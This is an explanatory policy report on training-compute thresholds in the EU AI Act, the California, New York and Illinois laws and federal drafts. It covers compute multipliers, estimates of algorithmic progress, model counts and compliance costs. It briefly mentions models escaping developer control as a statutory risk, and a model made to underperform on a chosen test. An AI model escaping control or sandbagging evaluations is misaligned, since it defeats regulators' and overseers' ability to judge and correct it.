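# Lobbying over AI compute thresholds: who gains from moving the line, and how regulators can resist capture

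## What is a compute threshold, and which AI laws use one?

A compute threshold is an amount of computation, written into a law, above which the law's duties apply to an AI model and the company that trained it. The law counts training compute, which is the arithmetic that computers perform while the model learns. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 operations. Laws in California, New York and Illinois use 10^26, ten times as much. A developer with a model above the threshold has many more duties than one without, and may have to publish a safety plan, report accidents to the state and, in some places, pay for an outside audit.

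Companies lobby legislators and agencies over where to set the threshold because that one number decides which companies the law covers. The worry is that this lobbying leads to regulatory capture, in which an industry steers its own regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's interests. Distinguishing capture from ordinary disagreement about the number requires knowing what it counts.

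### Counting the operations

The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two numbers. People use nearly the same abbreviation for operations per second, which is a speed, but compute thresholds concern the total number of operations. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) illustrates the difference with Nvidia's A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. A law review article, *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, compares the total to the distance a car has travelled, as opposed to how fast the car can go. CSIS, a Washington think tank, mixes up the two in *Toward a Federal Framework*, its 2026 comparison of AI laws, which spells out FLOPs as operations "per second" and then uses them as totals.

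For the language models that these laws mostly concern, a rule of thumb gives the total:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. The factor of six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes roughly two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

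Meta's Llama 3.1, a model from 2024, has 405 billion parameters in its largest version, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. The rule gives

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

The model's training took 3.8 × 10^25 operations, nearly four times the European threshold and a little over a third of the American one. With the same number of parameters, it would have needed about 41 trillion tokens to reach the American threshold of 10^26. Completing the original training in a week would take about 200,000 A100 chips running at their full rated speed, which no real training run attains.

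The rule covers only pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Developers then refine the model by fine-tuning it on selected examples and by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and learns from a score. The laws count this later work too. California's SB 53 (enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) counts "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications", and New York and Illinois use the same words. A recital of the EU Act counts both fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data.

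Heim and Koessler thought it was a mistake to count compute used after pre-training. They argued that the research linking compute to performance is based on pre-training, and that later phases usually added only about 1% to the total, or 14% in the largest case they knew of. Other firms also often fine-tune a model many times, and recounting each time would be a burden. Yet Heim and Koessler also cited estimates that these later refinements can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. Developers have put far more compute into reinforcement learning since 2024, so the legislators' decision to include later phases now looks like the better choice.

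There is no standard way to measure compute, and two honest engineers could reach somewhat different totals for the same model. Heim and Koessler did not think the details were critical, because the compute used for the largest models was growing about fourfold a year. That seems right for a company that far exceeds the threshold, but it is less reassuring for a near-frontier developer, meaning one whose largest models are within about a factor of ten of the threshold. A small difference in method could determine such a developer's legal status.

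### Why lawmakers chose compute

Legislators want to regulate dangerous capability, but nobody can test a model for that before it exists. Compute can be known in advance, because a developer has to plan and pay for its chips before training starts. The developer can therefore work out early whether it will cross the threshold. SB 53 makes use of this by defining "frontier developer" in a way that includes anyone who has begun training a model and intends to use more than 10^26 operations on it.

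Compute is also easy to calculate, and a third party such as the cloud company that rents out the chips can verify the figure without learning how the model works. Training at this scale costs many millions of dollars, so a high threshold leaves out universities and most small firms without a separate exemption.

Training compute also roughly tracks capability. As compute rises, together with data and model size, a model's errors in predicting text fall along a smooth curve. Practical abilities appear less evenly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recounts that smaller versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on a test of simple arithmetic, and that results jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. A regulator can therefore use compute to judge approximately how strong a model is, but not what it can do.

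The main weakness of a compute threshold is that compute is only a rough proxy for risk, since some large models are harmless and some smaller ones may not be. Training methods also improve each year, letting developers reach the same capability with less compute, so models trained at a fixed threshold gradually become more capable.

For these reasons, Heim and Koessler would use a compute threshold only as a first filter. When a model crosses it, the regulator should take notice and the company should have to test the model. The test results, not the compute figure, should then determine which precautions the company has to take.

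### The thresholds now in force or proposed

The figure of 10^26 comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. It was the first compute threshold to take effect anywhere. The order required companies training models above the threshold to notify the federal government, report how they protected the model's weights (the learned parameters, which anyone who steals them can run), and share the results of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model do harm). The number was meant to apply only until the Commerce Department defined its own technical conditions. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but by then the figure had spread, and CSIS found that most state bills still use it as their reference point.

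| Law or draft | Threshold (FLOP) | Revenue condition | Status in December 2026 | Who can change the number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | None | In force | European Commission |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 | Heavier duties above $500 million a year | In force | Legislature, on agency advice |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 | Heavier duties above $500 million a year | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Legislature, on agency advice |
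| Illinois, SB 315 | 10^26 | Heavier duties above $500 million a year | Signed; main duties start in 2027 and 2028 | Legislature, on agency advice |
| Great American AI Act (federal) | 10^26 | Exempt up to $50 million; heavier duties above $500 million | Discussion draft of June 2026 | Congress, on agency advice |
| Anthropic's draft bill (federal) | 10^25 | Text under revision | Circulating in Congress | Text under revision |

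New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, follows California's definitions almost word for word. Illinois was the third state to enact such a law, on 6 July 2026, and the first to require outside audits, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*.

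Congress has not passed an AI law with a compute threshold. Two House members, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, released a draft of the Great American AI Act to gather comments before formally introducing it (Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). By October 2026, their names were also on a FRONTIER Act, which Hashim judged much stronger than a rival draft from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models (*Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, 2026). David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration and a critic of Anthropic's bill, gave its threshold as 10^25 in a post reproduced by 24/7 Wall St. (*Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). That figure is provisional because Anthropic has promised to revise the draft (Stanciuc,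 *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026).

### What a developer must do once over the line

The duties these laws impose are more alike than their compute thresholds. Nearly all of them require a company above the threshold to write down how it manages the gravest risks, assess its models for those risks, publish some of this information, and tell the authorities when something goes wrong. The laws differ in how much they dictate the content of these duties.

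The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". Its provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and keep the model and its physical infrastructure secure. EU rules also set a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, above which developers must prepare technical documentation and a copyright policy.

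The American state laws have two tiers. Any developer above 10^26 must publish a short transparency report with each new model, covering details such as its release date, languages and intended uses. It must also report critical safety incidents, and it may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The statutes define that risk narrowly, as a single incident in which the model materially contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage. The harm must come from the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

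The second tier starts at $500 million of revenue in the previous calendar year. Affiliates' revenue counts, so a small laboratory inside a rich group is still covered. A company in this tier, called a "large frontier developer," must publish a framework describing how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk, follow that framework, review it every year, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from its internal use of its models. The company chooses most of what goes into the framework. The state can punish it mainly for failing to publish a framework, departing from it, or lying about it.

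New York and Illinois follow California's pattern but add to it. Both require incidents to be reported within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, though all three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours when there is an imminent danger to life. Both also require large developers to file a disclosure statement naming their main owners, and to pay a fee or contribute to the cost of supervision. New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. From 2028, Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor and developer may not hold a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the findings.

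The Great American AI Act would copy much of this into federal law and go further on audits. Representative Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes federally licensed auditors who would judge whether a company's precautions are adequate, as well as whether it had kept to its own plan. It also describes fines of up to $1 million a day. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the scope would change too, since a developer would need more than $50 million in revenue to count as a frontier developer at all.

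Suppose a start-up with $40 million in revenue trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. In California it would have to publish the short report and disclose accidents. Under the federal draft it would have none of the frontier duties. In the EU, which has no revenue floor, it would face the EU's full list of duties. So the compute threshold has to be read together with any revenue floor, and a company can gain as much from a change in the floor as from a change in the threshold.

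### Who can change the number

The EU's AI Act empowers the European Commission to amend the threshold by delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. The Commission's AI Office can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and a company may argue that its model poses no such risk despite exceeding the threshold. The European threshold is therefore easier to change than an American one, and less decisive for models near it.

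The three states put the threshold in the statute, so only the legislature can change it, with agencies advising. California's Department of Technology must recommend every year whether to update the definitions, starting by 1 January 2027. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will propose changes to that state's law from 2028, and the Illinois emergency management agency will do the same for Illinois from 2029. New York's office can also make rules and add reporting requirements, but its power is to implement the law, which does not appear to include changing the definition of a frontier model. Similarly, under the federal draft, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, would recommend updates each year from 2028, and the Secretary of Commerce could write rules on matters such as when a modified model counts as new.

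A federal threshold would also affect state law. SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to align its recommendations with any definition in federal law, to the extent that doing so fits the statute's purposes. The Great American AI Act would also suspend, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, probably including all three of these.

Whoever sets a compute threshold needs to know how much compute current models use, and the public record is poor. As of May 2026, according to CSIS, the research group Epoch AI listed only three models above 10^26 FLOP (xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5) and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. Six months later, Sacks put the leading models at roughly 10^27, as EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reported. The figures most likely differ because many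 developers no longer publish their compute use, so outsiders' lists miss some of the largest models. Companies then know facts that regulators need and cannot easily check, which economists call information asymmetry. SB 53 directs the Department of Technology to prefer definitions that people outside the company can verify. It also directs the department to consider input from industry, academics, open-source developers and other government bodies.

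## What is a compute multiplier, and why does the right threshold depend on it?

A compute multiplier is the factor by which a better method cuts the training compute needed to reach the same capability. If a developer finds a way to match last year's model with a third of the operations, the multiplier is 3. The improvement may come from the model's design, the training procedure or the data.

A model's effective compute is its training compute multiplied by its compute multiplier. It is the number of operations the developer would have needed to get the same result with the methods of a fixed baseline year. *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, projected that by around 2030 developers might train models with 1,000 times the compute of OpenAI's GPT-4. Once better methods are included, the effective compute would be about a million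 times GPT-4's, which implies a multiplier of 1,000.

Compute thresholds count raw operations, not effective compute. Suppose a legislature chooses 10^26 because it worries about what a model of that size can do in 2026. If methods improve threefold in a year, a developer can build an equally capable model in 2027 with a third of the operations, and the law no longer covers it. To keep covering that capability, the legislature would have to lower the threshold each year by the same factor:

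T(t) = T0 / m^t

Here T0 is the starting threshold, t is the number of years since then, and m is the yearly multiplier. Suppose the threshold is 10^26 at the start of 2026. If m is 3, the threshold two years later should be 10^26 / 9, or about 1.1 × 10^25. If m is 10, it should be 10^26 / 100, or 10^24. The two values of m differ by a factor of about 3.3, but the resulting legal thresholds differ by a factor of about 11 after two years and 37 after three.

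Someone who believes m is 3 could defend a threshold of 10^25 in 2028 as an update of the old American figure, but someone who believes m is 10 would think it ten times too high.

### Estimating the multiplier

Nobody observes the multiplier directly. Researchers usually estimate how much of the growth in capability can be explained by growth in compute, and attribute the rest to better methods. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists estimate productivity, as the growth in output that labour and capital don't explain. Any error in the other figures carries over into an estimate made this way, and many of the compute figures are outsiders' guesses.

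The usual estimate comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Anson Ho and colleagues, 2024), which covered 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), it found that every 8.4 months, developers needed only half as much pre-training compute to get equally good results. The 95% confidence interval for that period runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a yearly multiplier of about 2.7 (range 1.8 to 6.3), which most people round to 3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which a panel of experts wrote for governments, still relied on this study for its figure of 2 to 6 times a year.

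Ho has since become less confident in the result. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), he gave the study a much wider interval of 1.5 to 64, based on updated data. He also conceded that the study's statistical model treated all laboratories as having equally good methods at any given time, which is untrue. Parker Whitfill had argued that this could bias the estimate in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower.

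A newer approach measures capability with benchmarks, the standard tests that developers run on their models. Any single benchmark is of little use over a long period, because models soon get nearly everything right. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale. They then assumed that capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute:

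C = k log F + b

In the equation C = k ln F + b, C is the capability score, F is the training compute, and b is the quality of the methods. The slope k measures how much capability rises with a proportional increase in compute. The estimate of k comes from three families of Meta's Llama models, because Meta trained the different sizes within each family in the same way, and it averages 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the yearly multiplier is e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

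The estimate depends heavily on which model family k comes from. The original Llama models give a multiplier of 5, Llama 2 gives 4, and Llama 3.1 gives 20. The authors distrusted the Llama 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to drop it, so their full range runs from 1 to 50. When they followed the models with the best methods instead of the most capable ones, the central estimate rose to 9, with a range of 3 to 40. This is one of the main public estimates, and Google DeepMind, which has a stake in compute thresholds, paid for the study and employed two of its five authors.

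MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives much higher figures. MIRI is a Californian research institute that wants governments to stop the race to superhuman AI. Aaron Scher, who wrote the paper, took a series of capability levels on an index of ten benchmarks and measured how quickly the least compute any model had used to reach each level fell between 2023 and 2025. The median fall across levels was 16-fold per year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold.

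Some of Scher's trend lines pass through only two or three models, and the results for individual levels ranged from twofold to about 30,000-fold a year. On the forum LessWrong, where Scher posted *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic argued that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 and xAI's Grok 3, accounted for the result. Scher removed both and got an average of 44 and an unchanged median of 16, and the critic withdrew the objection. The critic still thought the method unreliable because its results varied so widely, and added that developers may tune newer models to do well on benchmarks, which Scher accepted. Scher's overall estimate is 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

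Scher's analysis also distinguishes catch-up progress from frontier progress. Catch-up progress is how quickly the compute needed to repeat an existing capability falls. Frontier progress is how much improved methods add to what the leading developers can do with a given amount of compute. Catch-up can be faster, because followers know that the goal is attainable and can train on the leader's outputs. A law meant to cover a fixed capability should use the catch-up rate, because its threshold has to track how little compute anyone would need to reach a known danger. Using a multiplier of 3, which comes from pre-training alone, would probably lower such a threshold too slowly.

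### Gains that depend on scale

Experiments can estimate compute savings without relying on the poor public data. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small models with and without the main innovations of the past decade. Together, the improvements they tested cut compute 7.9-fold relative to an LSTM, an older type of network. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted a 21.7-fold cut, so combining individual estimates can exaggerate the joint effect. Both figures are far below the 22,000-fold gain that the 2024 benchmark study implied for 2012 to 2023.

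To explain this, they proposed that the most important innovations help large models far more than small ones. The two that stood out were the move from LSTMs to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better rule for dividing compute between model size and data. Extrapolating to 2023 compute budgets, they estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold, or about 2.1 times a year. The two changes accounted for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. At around 10^16 operations, the gain over the whole period might have been only about 20-fold.

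Epoch AI objected that the experiments used at most 10^18 operations, while the conclusions extended to about 10^23. Still, the basic finding is plausible, and it undermines the formula's assumption of a single m. The multiplier for a capability that once took 10^26 operations may differ from the multiplier for one that took 10^22. The multiplier also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of ever-larger transformers that all use one popular efficiency technique. The multiplier grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs but stays at 2 when measured against ordinary transformers, and a company could truthfully give a regulator either answer.

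Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, ran a similar experiment with newer recipes and data. They trained models on different combinations of published training recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10^19 operations. Better data cut the compute needed 12-fold over the six years, while better recipes cut it 3.7-fold. Together the gains came to 1.57 times a year, with a range of 1.49 to 1.65. That range is narrow because the small experiment was precise, and we can infer little from it about the largest models. Patel and Han thought many recipe improvements would help only at larger scale, but that careful data selection might matter less there.

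Some published figures measure the cost of using a model instead of the compute needed to train it. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell 5- to 10-fold a year, partly because of cheaper chips and competition between sellers. After removing the effect of hardware, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports that algorithmic improvements account for a 3.2-fold fall a year for openly available models. That is close to the older estimate for pre-training, but the raw price figures would be the wrong input for setting a training threshold.

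In February 2026, Epoch AI's Ho reviewed the published estimates and made a best guess that training methods become 10 times as efficient each year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50 times. This covers all training, including the later phases that most studies miss. Ho called the evidence "pretty shoddy" and noted that, at this rate, the methods behind the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as those behind OpenAI's GPT-2, released almost six years earlier, although the two designs are fairly similar. Better data may explain much of the gap, but Ho was not sure that the numbers added up.

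The table shows what each central estimate would do to a threshold of 10^26 after two years.

| Source | What it measures | Yearly multiplier (range) | Threshold after two years (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Pre-training of small models | 1.57 (1.49–1.65) | 4.1 × 10^25 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pre-training, extrapolated to 2023 budgets | 2.1 | 2.3 × 10^25 |
| *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 2.7 (1.8–6.3) | 1.4 × 10^25 |
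| Ho and colleagues | Most capable models | 6 (1–50) | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| Ho and colleagues | Models with the best methods | 9 (3–40) | 1.2 × 10^24 |
| Epoch AI | Best guess for all training | 10 (2–50) | 10^24 |
| MIRI | Catch-up, median | 16 | 3.9 × 10^23 |
| MIRI | Catch-up, weighted average | 60 | 2.8 × 10^22 |

The highest and lowest thresholds differ by a factor of about 1,500. The lowest is below the 10^23 at which the EU's basic documentation duties begin. Part of the spread is real uncertainty, but part arises because the studies measure different things, such as small or large models, and pre-training alone or all training. If a regulator asks for "the" multiplier without specifying these things, whoever answers can choose from a wide range of defensible numbers.

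Companies already offer their own figures. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) records that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that the rate was about 4 times a year. Anthropic's safety policy used 3 times a year for improvements made after pre-training, and Epoch AI noted that the company called this an informal estimate and gave no reasoning for it. Leading developers can run experiments at scales that outside researchers cannot afford, so their figures could be the best available, but outsiders have no good way to check them.

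### Capability from other sources

A legislature could handle changes in pre-training methods by updating its threshold from time to time, but a 2025 Epoch AI essay, written with contributors to a Google DeepMind policy newsletter, argued that this would not be enough. When the EU drafted its AI Act, pre-training took up 90–99% of all training compute. Developers have since found other ways to make models more capable, which relate differently to compute or use compute that the laws may not count.

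The clearest case is reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI probably built on it. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on graduate-level science questions and from 50% to 95% on hard mathematics problems. The extra training probably took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, although o1 also used more compute when answering. Using the same amount of compute for further pre-training would have made almost no difference.

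The laws count an operation in reinforcement learning the same as one in pre-training, so a developer that shifts compute from pre-training to reasoning can build a stronger model with a smaller total under the law. OpenAI did something like this in 2025. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on the later phases of training with a smaller model. On the capability scale of Ho and colleagues, GPT-5 scored 2.65 and GPT-4.5 scored 2.09, a gap of about a year's progress at the frontier.

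Distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher", is harder for the laws to handle. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with about 3% of the teacher's training compute. Epoch AI found that compute rules typically count only the student's training, although much of what the student learns comes from compute used on the teacher. Other upstream work can also go uncounted, such as training separate reward models to grade a model's attempts during reinforcement learning and using AI to build the tasks it practises on.

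Distillation lets developers copy an existing capability with less compute, but somebody has to train the teacher model first. A compute threshold can therefore still catch a new capability when it first appears in a very large model, even if it misses later copies trained with less compute. How much it matters that the threshold misses these copies depends on whether the law is meant to give early warning or to control everyone who has the capability.

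Users can also raise a model's performance after training by giving it more compute for each task, known as inference compute. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) offers a rough conversion, in which each tenfold increase in inference compute is worth 0.7 of a tenfold increase in pre-training compute. A model trained with 10^24 operations and given 10,000 times the usual inference compute would then perform like one trained with 10^(24 + 0.7 × 4), or nearly 10^27, operations. Its training compute would still be a hundred times below the American threshold.

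The conversion does not hold everywhere. Extra inference helps most with problems whose answers are easy to check, such as mathematics and programming, and many techniques stop helping beyond a certain amount of computation. Ord noted that laboratories were quickly raising those limits. Tools such as web search and coding environments also add capability without extra training.

*Beyond Training* (2026) compared the existing threshold regimes and found that none imposes a duty based on inference. An inference threshold would be awkward, because the same model would be above it for one customer and below it for another. Ord suggested covering models above 10^26, plus models above a lower figure such as 10^24 if their developers had trained them to use heavy inference. That would cover more of the right models, but the rule would be less clear.

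In 2024, Heim and Koessler expected improvements made after pre-training to be gradual and unlikely to let a model skip several generations of growth in compute. But Epoch AI later estimated that one such improvement, reasoning training, gave early reasoning models a gain equivalent to roughly ten times more compute on some benchmarks, which matches the gap between the European and American thresholds. The largest developers use these techniques too, however, so the models with the most compute may well remain the most capable. For that reason Epoch AI, like Heim and Koessler, still considered compute thresholds useful as a first filter.

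### Should the threshold fall or rise?

The formula shows how to keep a threshold tied to a capability, but not whether a government should do so. Heim and Koessler found that better efficiency is a reason both to lower the threshold and to raise it. The case for lowering it is that a dangerous capability takes less compute to reach every year. But this also means more small organisations can afford to reach that capability, so a threshold that falls with it will eventually cover start-ups and university groups. The case for raising the threshold is that covering them increases both the burden on them and the regulator's cost of supervising them.

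A 2024 CNAS projection estimated that better methods and cheaper chips together cut the cost of training a model of any given capability about 1,000-fold in five years. A model that cost $100 million would then cost about $100,000. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that the threshold has to keep falling if models below it can be catastrophically dangerous, but acknowledges that regulating by compute would no longer be feasible if a single consumer graphics card could eventually train such a model.

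Cheaper chips let more companies afford to train a model with 10^26 operations, but they don't change what that model can do. Better methods make it more capable. The EU's AI Act tells the European Commission to consider "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency" when it changes the threshold. Heim and Koessler thought the mention of hardware might reflect a misunderstanding, because cheaper hardware is a reason to reconsider how many companies the law covers, not how risky their models are.

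A fixed capability may also become less dangerous with time. Software companies can use AI to find and repair the flaws that attackers would exploit, and institutions can learn to cope with new kinds of fraud or failure. Regulators may discover that models they feared are fairly harmless. For Heim and Koessler, the multiplier therefore sets only an upper limit on how quickly a threshold needs to fall. Adding a factor to the formula makes the point precise:

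T(t) = T0 × (a / m)^t

Here a is the factor by which the effective compute that society can safely tolerate grows each year. If defences do not improve, a is 1 and the formula is the same as the original. If a equals m, the threshold can stay where it is. If a is larger than m, the threshold should rise.

This argument is reasonable but easy to abuse, because a is even harder to measure than m. A company that wants a higher threshold can accept a high estimate of m and claim that defences are keeping pace. Heim and Koessler themselves noted that AI might help attackers more than defenders, or that attackers might become more numerous. In that case a would be below 1, and the threshold would have to fall faster than the multiplier alone implies.

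A government might instead want to regulate only the most advanced models of the day, in which case the threshold should rise with the largest training runs. The compute used for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. At that rate, a threshold of 10^26 would rise to 2.5 × 10^27 after two years, while a threshold tied to fixed capability, with m at 10, would fall to 10^24. The choice of purpose therefore makes a 2,500-fold difference to the threshold, far more than the elevenfold difference between multipliers of 3 and 10.

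*Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* (2024), an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, defended a slowly rising threshold. Regulators would require tests of every model above the current frontier and raise the threshold if the tests found nothing dangerous. Start-ups would stay exempt, and regulators would find new dangers in the biggest models first. The article left open what to do once a danger began to spread to smaller models, which is when the argument for lowering the threshold is strongest.

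The EU's Act contains elements of both approaches. It defines the capabilities it covers by comparison with the most advanced models, which Heim and Koessler read as referring to a moving frontier. On that reading, the threshold should rise over time. But the Act also lists algorithmic improvements among the reasons to amend the threshold, and these justify lowering it if the aim is to hold capability fixed. Companies can therefore cite the Act in support of either a higher or a lower threshold.

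Heim and Koessler advised against writing the threshold in effective compute, even though it would then adjust automatically as methods improved. Experts do not agree on which performance test to use or when to apply it, and nobody can calculate the figure reliably until training is over. A company could also make a model do badly on the chosen test, and publishing the figure might reveal trade secrets. They thought effective compute was best suited to companies' internal use, because companies have the data to calculate it. A regulator would have to take the company's word for the figure when deciding whether the law applied.

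## Who gains when the threshold rises, and who gains when it falls?

A developer cares first about whether its own models exceed the threshold, and then about whether its rivals' models do. Moving the threshold therefore matters most to developers near the frontier.

### How many models each threshold covers

In December 2023, The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* counted two models above the European threshold of 10^25 operations, one from OpenAI and, tentatively, one from the start-up Inflection. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had found 33 and could not rule out another 22.

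Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecasts the number of models above the American threshold of 10^26. It first projects the largest training run of each year from spending on chips, the computation each dollar buys, and the length of the run. On recent trends, the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year. The paper then assumes that other models will fall below the largest one in roughly the pattern of 2010 to 2024, when a few models were near the top and most used far less compute. Finally, it assumes that the yearly number of notable models grows by 18% a year and counts how many exceed the threshold.

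The median forecast is about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. If investment levels off, the forecast is about 10 by 2027 and 61 by 2030. If investment booms and spreads to more developers, it is about 80 by 2027 and 528 by 2030. The forecast counts a base model and the later versions built on it as one model, so a law that counted each version separately would cover more models.

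A threshold tied to the largest training run would cover far fewer models. Epoch AI also projected how many models each year would use more than a tenth of the largest run's compute. The historical median is three a year, and the central forecast for 2030 is 11, with a range from 3 to 56. The figure of 235 is a total over several years, so the two counts are not strictly comparable, but the fixed threshold's count grows about eightfold in three years, while the relative threshold's grows by 11% a year. A relative threshold would, however, have the odd side effect of releasing some of the leading company's rivals from the law whenever it trained a bigger model.

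The forecast was for about ten models above 10^26 by 2026, but CSIS found three on Epoch AI's public list in May of that year. Developers may have trained fewer large models than expected, though undisclosed training runs probably explain more of the gap.

The estimates are also imprecise enough to change which side of a threshold a model appears to be on. In mid-2025, Epoch AI put OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 operations and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, speculatively, at 1.5 × 10^26. In the list that CSIS used a year later, GPT-4.5 was above 10^26 and Opus 4 was not. When a developer publishes too little, Epoch AI often infers the compute from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method put Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B at 1.5 × 10^25, above the European threshold, although the model had used 7.9 × 10^24,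 which is below it.

The duties fall on companies, so the number of developers matters more than the number of models. Epoch AI's 33 models came from only twelve developers, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of them. According to interface, a think tank, the drafters of the EU's code of practice similarly expected the rules for the riskiest models to cover 5 to 15 providers at any time.

At a threshold of 10^26, at most four of the twelve companies would have remained: xAI, Anthropic and possibly OpenAI and Google, several of whose models had no numerical estimate. The other eight were Meta, Nvidia, Huawei, ByteDance, Saudi Aramco, Zhipu AI, Mistral and Inflection. Some of these are among the richest companies in the world, and a higher threshold would have helped them as much as the start-ups on the list.

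### What compliance costs

The most detailed cost estimate for large models comes from The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit. It priced the duties in the European Parliament's draft of the AI Act, which it considered the strictest version under negotiation. The estimate assumes that each model needs five extra staff for at least three months of internal testing, as well as outside evaluators and a system for documentation and quality control.

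| Training compute (FLOP) | Internal testing | Outside evaluation | Documentation and quality system | Total | Share of investment in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | €363,000 | €101,000 | €360,000 | €824,000 | 1.34% |
| 10^25 | €483,000 | €138,000 | €360,000 | €981,000 | 0.42% |
| 10^26 | €644,000 | €410,000 | €360,000 | €1,414,000 | 0.07% |

Between the first row and the last, compute rises 100-fold and the developer's investment about 33-fold, but compliance costs rise only 1.7-fold. Documentation costs the same for models of every size, and testing costs rise much less than proportionally with size. Compliance is therefore close to a fixed cost per model, so it takes a larger share of a smaller developer's budget.

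The percentages are probably too low for smaller developers. The Future Society counted the full purchase price of the chips as part of the investment, although developers can rent chips or reuse them for other models. It also assumed the same €41 million staff bill at every scale, based on OpenAI's spending in 2022. Anthropic's chief executive put the training cost of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at a few tens of millions of dollars, and Epoch AI estimated its training compute at 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Compliance costs of about €1 million would be a few per cent of that training cost. The Future Society was also arguing for stricter rules when it published these figures, and the final Act differs from the draft it priced.

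In September 2024, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed quarterly reports for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It estimated that the reports would take 5,000 hours a year in total. It thought that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them "well-resourced technology companies". If there were 15, each would spend about 333 hours a year on average.

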